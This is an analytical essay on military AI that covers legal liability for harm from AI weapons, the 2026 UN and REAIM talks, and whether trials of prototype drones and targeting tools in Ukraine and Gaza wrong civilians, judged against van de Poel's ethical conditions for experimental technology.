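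### Who answers for harm

Suppose a foreign company sends a prototype to Ukraine, a Ukrainian crew flies it and it kills a farmer. Ukraine is responsible for what its armed forces do and cannot shift that responsibility to the company. Under the protocol, a state may have to pay compensation if it violated the rules. If Ukraine reviewed the prototype and took feasible precautions, but a fault that nobody could have expected caused the death, it may not have violated the rules and so would have no legal duty to pay. If it skipped the review, it violated Article 36 whether or not anyone died.

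Commanders face criminal charges only for much worse conduct. The protocol makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully", which the Yugoslavia tribunal read to include recklessness. A commander who knew that a drone often marked tractors as targets and sent it over farms anyway might meet that test. The International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, which would be harder to prove. As Kwik notes, a commander who did not know of a risk lacks the guilty mind that a crime requires, even if somebody could have discovered the risk. Superiors can also be held responsible for crimes by subordinates that they should have prevented, but this rule does not apply to a drone, because a drone is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime.

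The exporting state may also be responsible. Buchan argues that states must prevent companies on their territory from supplying weapons that do not comply with the law of armed conflict. An export official could easily tell that a munition nobody can aim does not comply, but she would need test results to judge a learned model that performs well in one place and badly in another.

The supplier is usually the hardest party to hold liable. In 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending, as an attacking plane might. Relatives of the victims sued the United States and companies that had helped build Aegis. An American appeals court dismissed the case in 1992, reasoning that in combat nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people the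 military directs force against. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian victims without accepting legal liability.

American law also shields many suppliers from claims by injured soldiers. In a 1988 case about a helicopter crash, the Supreme Court held that the maker of military equipment is not liable for its design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the maker warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. It is unclear what would count as a precise specification for a model that nobody can fully describe. The warning condition is easier to apply, and it gives a company that knows its drone has never flown in snow a strong reason to say so in writing.

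After a strike on a tractor, the supplier may truthfully say that it met its specification, the reviewer that the review relied on summer tests, and the commander that he or she followed the approved conditions and had heard of no fault. An investigator would then have to ask who decided that the army could do without the winter trials, and on what evidence. That person may be the general, but a court would struggle to hold her criminally liable for the decision.

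### What states agreed in 2026

Governments discussed military AI at several meetings in 2026 but agreed on no binding rule about testing. At the REAIM summit on responsible military AI, held in Spain in February, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a non-binding declaration that supports risk assessments and robust testing. The United States and China did not endorse it. The United Nations talks in Geneva in June, for which Human Rights Watch wrote its briefing, were informal exchanges rather than treaty negotiations.

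The expert group on autonomous weapons produced the most detailed text. In January, civil society groups were still objecting that its draft treated legal reviews, testing and training as recommendations (Acheson, 2026, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*). By September, the paragraph on legal reviews used the word "must". According to a United Nations transcript, Mexico argued during the final session that reviews were needed to identify in advance the conditions in which an autonomous weapon could comply with the law. Mexico's position is close to what supporters of limited fielding want.

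The "must" added less than it might appear to. Turkey, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, stated before the report's adoption that such wording reflected only duties each state already had, and that accepting it did not make Article 36 customary law. It also said that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share source code or training data, according to a United Nations transcript. Independent testers can do a good deal without either, but they would find it harder to check whether a model's training data included its test pictures.

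The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the final report a week later. The United Nations' transcript of the meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records him listing measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life. The measures rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. The group adopted this requirement by consensus, and it comes close to the argument for establishing a weapon's behaviour before fielding. But armies could run very different numbers of trials, from ten to ten thousand, and each claim to understand a drone's effects.

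Delegations drew different conclusions from the report. Russia told the same meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could bring large advantages. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and the deletion of important paragraphs. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the text did not reflect all the progress of the talks but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that more than 70 states had by then supported using the group's work as a basis for negotiations.

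Negotiations on a binding protocol for AI weapons have not begun. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that when November's conference began, a majority supported a proposal to negotiate one by 2028. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" and reportedly also objected to "prohibitions and restrictions". On the last morning, "elaborate" replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was dropped. Governments agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain or whether it would be binding.

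Until states agree on a new instrument, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I and the rules on attacks remain the main binding law on a general's choice between testing military AI before fielding it and improving it in combat. Supporters of testing first want a treaty to specify how much an army must know about a system before fielding it. Because the new instrument needs consensus, Russia or the United States can block such a requirement.

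## The objection that people are being used as test subjects

If a prototype drone mistakes a farmer's tractor for a truck and attacks it, he would probably lose a case under the bans on human experiments, but he could still say that the army had wronged him. He never agreed to live under its test flights, and he bore the risk while other people gained the knowledge. His complaint doesn't depend on any treaty, and he could make it even if the drone missed him, because the army would still have put him at risk.

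Human Rights Watch wrote in its June briefing that "the battlefield has become a testing ground". People who say this may be making any of four charges: that the people at risk were never asked for their consent, that the army uses them as a means to an end, that some people bear the risks while others get the benefits, or that an army with something to test has a reason to seek more fighting. An army can be guilty of one of these without being guilty of the others.

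### Consent, use and unfair shares

A doctor needs each patient's consent to test a new drug, but an army cannot ask everyone who lives near a front. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, argues that individual consent is a poor fit for new technologies. Engineers can seldom identify everyone a new chemical plant might harm, and even if they could, requiring everyone's consent would let one resident block a plant that benefits the whole region. They also cannot inform residents of risks that nobody has discovered yet. So an army does not wrong the people who live near a front merely by testing AI there without their consent, but it owes them some other protection.

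The philosopher Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat a person merely as a means. A drone crew that mistakes a farmer's tractor for a military truck seldom does this, because the crew did not need the farmer to be there. But suppose engineers test whether an armed drone can tell tractors from trucks by sending it over a road that farmers use. They now need the farmer on the road, which is much closer to using him. Russian drones have hunted civilians in the Ukrainian city of Kherson, and the Lieber Institute's *The Continuing Autonomous Arms Race* (2025) reports that residents suspect the Russian army does this to train its pilots. If they are right, this is far worse, because the pilots are using people as practice targets, though killing them would be a war crime whatever the purpose.

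It is easier to show that the risks and benefits of testing are shared unfairly. In *Why Ukraine should not become a testing ground*, a 2023 article in The Conversation, the legal scholar Lauren Sanders warns that weapons suppliers may also want to try out their products in a real war, which risks harming civilians and further damaging Ukraine's infrastructure. On the Russian side, she wrote, Iran's Shahed drones were apparently undergoing field tests in Ukraine, and these harmed Ukrainians without benefiting them. Galeotti (2022), in *Ukraine is becoming a showroom for modern weaponry*, traces the practice to the Spanish Civil War, which Hermann Göring saw as a chance "to test my young Luftwaffe".

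Ukraine benefits more from Western prototypes than Spaniards did from German bombers, because its own soldiers use the ones that pass the trials. The trials also have a downside for outsiders. In the Financial Times' *Ukraine provides ideal ‘testing ground’ for western weaponry* (2023), Jack Watling of the think tank RUSI said that the West had learnt a great deal about Russian systems but had exposed many of its own capabilities to Russia and China. Still, a country that buys a drone in five years will get one whose worst faults appeared over another country's farmland.

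### Prototype warfare

In *‘Prototype warfare’*, Hoijtink (2022) makes the fullest case that armies have come to want trials for their own sake. The term "prototype warfare" dates from 1998, when the American officer Robert Leonhard argued that technology would soon change too fast for mass production, and that armies should field small numbers of prototypes made for particular missions. Jack Shanahan adopted it while running Project Maven, and the British army did so later. A British general wrote that deployed operations would become "the ultimate laboratories for innovation".

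Hoijtink accepts that armies have always experimented in war, but she argues that experimenting has now become the goal. A prototype that works justifies the next one, and one that fails still produces data and a reason to run a better experiment, so no result counts against continuing. Meanwhile, people "over there" suffer the consequences when prototypes fail.

Hoijtink's main case is a Dutch army data centre. In March 2020 the centre began collecting data on the pandemic, and later on Dutch protest movements, without a legal basis. When a newspaper revealed this in November, the defence minister replied that the centre was merely "experimental in character". By her account, the minister also admitted that the army had used the pandemic as a pretext because it could not try the technology in combat at the time.

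The Dutch case is good evidence that an army eager to experiment will look for a chance to do so, and that officials may use the word "experiment" to excuse what the rules forbid, but it is not evidence that any state has started or prolonged a war to collect data. More plausibly, a crew with a new drone whose manufacturer is waiting for footage may be tempted to attack a doubtful target that it would otherwise have left alone, or to keep flying after it has learned what it needed. An army can remove much of this temptation by fixing the number of flights and a closing date before the trial starts.

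Some supporters of prototype warfare do not want endless trials. RUSI's *Prototype Warfare in the Maritime Domain* recommends the approach to the Royal Navy as a way to benefit from experiments without ending up with a fleet of experimental vessels.

### Gaza as a place of experiment

*Israel's A.I. Experiments in Gaza War Raise Ethical Concerns* (Frenkel and Odenheimer, 2025), published in The New York Times, reported that Israel had developed new AI tools to gain an advantage in the war, sometimes with fatal consequences. One tool helped Israel kill Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander who had helped plan the attacks of 7 October 2023. Israeli intelligence could not find him in the first weeks of the war. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the story, engineers in the intelligence unit 8200 added AI to a roughly ten-year-old listening tool, which located Biari from his phone calls.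 Four Israeli officials said that the military had cleared AI technology for deployment immediately after the attacks.

The Week's *Ethical concerns dominate Israel's expansive use of AI in Gaza* (2025) reports that the strike on Biari also killed 50 people whom the Israeli military classed as combatants. Airwars counted more than 125 dead civilians. American officials asked Israel to explain its reasoning for such strikes. The Israeli military says its assessments of collateral damage follow the law of armed conflict, according to the NZ Herald.

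The tool located the right man, and somebody then decided that killing him justified bombing a crowded refugee camp, so a faulty tool did not cause the deaths, whatever the true toll. Israel's limit on acceptable civilian deaths seems to matter more here than how new the software was. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, said that in 2014 the limit was one civilian for a high-level militant. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli human rights group, cites soldiers' testimony that it rose to about 15 for a low-level Hamas member in the Gaza war. Under a limit like that, even a tool that makes no mistakes can lead to more civilian deaths, because it finds more targets.

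The charge of experimenting fits the speed of the clearance better. If the military cleared its tools within days, its staff had little time to learn how often one of them located a caller in the wrong building, and families in those buildings could have been harmed before the staff found out.

### Van de Poel's conditions

Van de Poel offers a way to judge what an army owes to people whose consent it cannot get. He calls a technology experimental if there is little experience of operating it, and sets sixteen conditions for introducing such a technology. He derives them from medical ethics and codes for research on human subjects, and treats each as a duty that a stronger reason can override. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* has since applied them to AI at work. Van de Poel did not write the conditions for weapons, which harm people when they work properly, so they are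 most useful here for judging harm to anyone who is not a lawful target.

The listening tool will serve as the example of the targeting aid, and the best public example of the drone trial is an account by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone engineer. He says that around 2024, ten quadcopters flew at Russian positions near Bakhmut with no connection to their operators. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. By his account, operators then sent other drones to look and found that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* retells the story and notes that his statements are the only evidence for it.

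An army should try every other reasonable way to learn before testing in combat. The ten drones had no video link for the Russians to jam, so their makers could have learned much of what they learned near Bakhmut by flying them over a range with dummy trucks, though not how Russian soldiers would react. Israeli analysts could have tried the listening tool on recorded calls from people whose whereabouts they already knew. An army cannot assume that a language model's maker has done this kind of testing. *Testing the Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2026) points out that the tests used to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell do not cover international law or military decision support.

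The army also has to monitor the trial and be able to stop it. Nobody could watch the ten drones attack or call them back. The inspection afterwards could show that a soldier was dead, but probably not whether he had been trying to surrender. Analysts can switch off a listening tool between targets, which is an advantage if they hear about its mistakes. Van de Poel adds that monitoring should respect privacy, but the listening tool works by intercepting phone calls.

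The use of the drones did better than Israel's use of its tool at containing the risk and scaling up gradually. There were ten drones, near a ruined town that nearly all its residents had left, so they could kill few civilians however badly they failed. Israel introduced its tool during a huge bombing campaign over a territory of about two million people. It could instead have used the tool for a few targets and confirmed each location by other means. Van de Poel also warns against technologies that people can no longer give up, and against experiments that weaken people's ability to cope with surprises. An army can guard against both by keeping enough analysts who know how to find a target without the tool.

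Both armies could reasonably expect some benefit, as van de Poel requires. Ukraine needed drones that jamming could not stop, and Israel also used its audio tool to look for hostages. He also requires clear responsibilities, and the drone flight looks worse on that condition. Ukraine's defence ministry now forbids fully autonomous operation and requires people to verify targets. If that rule already applied around 2024, somebody broke or waived it.

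Instead of individual consent, van de Poel would have the army inform people, get approval from a democratically legitimate body, give people some influence over the trial and let them leave it. Ukraine could do much of this for its own villagers by warning them, letting a mayor object to a flight path and paying for buses so they can leave. But it can't warn Russian soldiers, who can leave the trial only by retreating or surrendering, and surrendering won't protect them from a drone that attacks everything it sees.

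Israel's elected government could approve the listening tool, but the people of Gaza had no vote in Israel and could not get away. In October 2023, Israel ordered all residents of northern Gaza, more than a million people, to leave within 24 hours, but they had no safe route or destination, according to Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024).

The remaining conditions require extra protection for vulnerable people, a fair distribution of dangers and benefits, and compensation for irreversible harm. Van de Poel includes them partly because a majority might otherwise vote to sacrifice a few people for the common good. Children in Gaza gained nothing from a tool that helped Israel find its enemies, whereas Ukrainian children near the front at least live in the country that the drones defend. Money cannot undo a death, but a foreign manufacturer could pay into a compensation fund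 before its first trial flight, whether or not a court would hold it liable.

Neither case meets the conditions. Ukraine could fix most of the faults in a drone trial without ending the trial, but no software change would give people in an enemy city a say. An army that attacks such a city therefore has to be stricter about the conditions it can meet, such as learning the tool's error rate beforehand and starting with few targets.

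### What armies can say in reply

Every weapon used in combat has a first use there, with people nearby, so first use cannot be wrong in itself. But the risks to those people can differ greatly. Sanders writes that most of the new weapon technologies sent to Ukraine had first gone through controlled tests or simulations. Their first use therefore exposed Ukrainian civilians to far fewer unknown risks than an untested prototype would have.

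The objection almost entirely fails for enemy soldiers, because they are lawful targets however new the weapon is. They still have a claim not to suffer needlessly and to be able to surrender, so the army should find out before the first flight whether its drone recognises raised hands.

Soldiers who enlisted or were conscripted have not volunteered for a company's trial. Americans have argued over a medical version of this problem. In 1990, regulators let the Pentagon give troops in the Gulf drugs without their consent, for uses the regulators had not approved. Congress later let only the president waive consent in such cases. An army can hardly ask every soldier to approve every drone, but it can tell a crew that their drone is a prototype and what about it has not been tested.

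Armies also reply that they fight to win, and that whatever they learn is a by-product. *Editors' Overview* introduces the work of the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who distinguishes experiments that seek knowledge about the world from action-guiding ones, which try out a means to a practical end, as when a gardener tries a new fertiliser to grow bigger tomatoes. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation* defines an experiment as always having the explicit aim of learning. By that definition, a commander who sends a new drone at a truck because she needs the truck destroyed is not experimenting, even if engineers later study the video.

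To check whether people were used as test subjects, one can ask whether the commander would have made the same attack with the same weapon if nobody had been going to record it. Suppose she chose the prototype over a howitzer that would have done just as well, because the maker wanted footage. The soldier driving the targeted truck faced almost the same risk either way, but a farmer down the road faced extra risk for the sake of the footage, and so did her own crew if the prototype brought them closer to the enemy.

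The by-product reply is also hard to reconcile with the case for fielding early. Hegseth's January memorandum calls for "continuous field experimentation". A department that gives what it will learn as a reason to field a weapon cannot then call the learning a by-product when people near the target object.

Ukraine has a better answer, because it is defending its own people. "When facing an existential threat, you will use whatever means possible," Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media. His remark only describes what states do, but medical ethics contains something close to a justification. The Helsinki Declaration, a code for medical research, allows an unproven treatment that offers hope when no effective one exists. A country facing conquest is in a similar position. Its citizens bear the risks of both faulty drones and losing the war,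 and their government can weigh one against the other. Ukraine's case is also stronger because, according to The Cairo Review's *Governing AI Under Fire in Ukraine*, it is developing legal safeguards alongside its weapons.

The comparison with a patient is limited because a patient risks only his own life. A government can accept risks for its citizens much more readily than for anyone else, and even among citizens it should not make villages near the front bear all of them. States in danger are also tempted to loosen their rules. AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* reports that Ukraine has updated its drone training to treat relatively ambiguous targets as threats, which makes automated drones more likely to attack civilians, wounded soldiers and friendly troops. According to the NZ Herald, some supporters of Israel's AI programme also call rapid innovation essential to national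 survival. The appeal to survival must have a limit, because otherwise people in Gaza would have no grounds for complaint however often the software was wrong.

A foreign supplier cannot use Ukraine's emergency as an excuse, because it is not facing conquest itself. Sanders thinks it unfair and unrealistic to expect Ukraine to test donated weapons while it fights for survival. She wants donors to check that soldiers can use a weapon lawfully and to train them to do so. Ukraine's invitation to foreign companies doesn't remove this duty. As van de Poel notes, consent alone is usually not enough to prevent exploitation, and a government short of weapons cannot easily refuse an unfinished one. A fair supplier would complete its range trials at home, say in writing what it had not tested, and give Ukraine the corrected version before other customers.

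The remaining reply is that delay harms civilians too, because early trials may bring safer weapons sooner. A statement published by Amnesty International USA disputes the premise, saying that real deployments show AI making war more violent and destructive, not more precise or humane. The evidence on both sides is thin. According to the Lieber Institute, adding AI to small attack drones has reportedly raised Ukraine's strike rate from between 30 and 50 per cent to around 80 per cent, but that figure does not cover harm to civilians. If a particular drone is safer than the artillery it replaces, people who live where the army first uses it benefit immediately and have little reason to object. The reply is much weaker if they suffer the early mistakes and people elsewhere get the improved version.

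### Does a favourable count of lives settle the matter?

Suppose that artillery kills 50 civilians a year in each of two districts. The army tries a new drone in the eastern district, where it kills 80 in the first year. Engineers then repair it, and in the second year the army uses it in both districts and it kills 30 in each. Alternatively, the army could keep using artillery in both districts for the first year while engineers test the drone on a range. They would miss some faults that combat would have revealed, so the drone would kill 40 in each district in the second year.

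| What the army does | Eastern deaths over two years | Western deaths over two years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its artillery | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Tries the drone in the east, then uses it in both districts | 110 | 80 | 190 |
| Tests the drone on a range, then uses it in both districts | 90 | 90 | 180 |

Compared with keeping the artillery, the trial leads to twenty fewer deaths in the west and ten more in the east, a net saving of ten lives. But nobody asked the people in the east for their consent. Medical researchers could not defend such a trial by pointing to the net saving, because the Declaration of Helsinki puts the rights and interests of research subjects above the knowledge a study might produce.

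In war, unlike in medicine, an army may accept some civilian deaths for the military advantage of an attack. But the advantage has to come from the attack itself. If a commander could also count what the army learns from a strike, she could justify some civilian deaths even when the target was worthless, because an army can learn something from every strike.

A lower expected death toll answers the objection much better when the people at risk also benefit. If the drone would kill 40 people in the east in its first year and artillery would kill 50, using the drone makes every resident safer, assuming they all face about the same danger. The army could then defend its choice to any of them. That is probably as close to consent as the army can get in a war, but it needs good evidence for the figure of 40 before the first flight.

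The comparison also has to include every reasonable option. The trial compares well with the artillery but badly with testing on the range, which saves another ten lives and spreads the danger evenly. An officer who compared the trial only with doing nothing would miss this better option.

Schwarz (2025), in *On the new demise of ethics*, warns that computational reasoning has gradually eroded the status of ethics. An officer who read only the last column of the table would be an example of this. But refusing to count deaths would not help the people in the east, who need somebody to work out that 20 more of them would die under the trial than under range testing.
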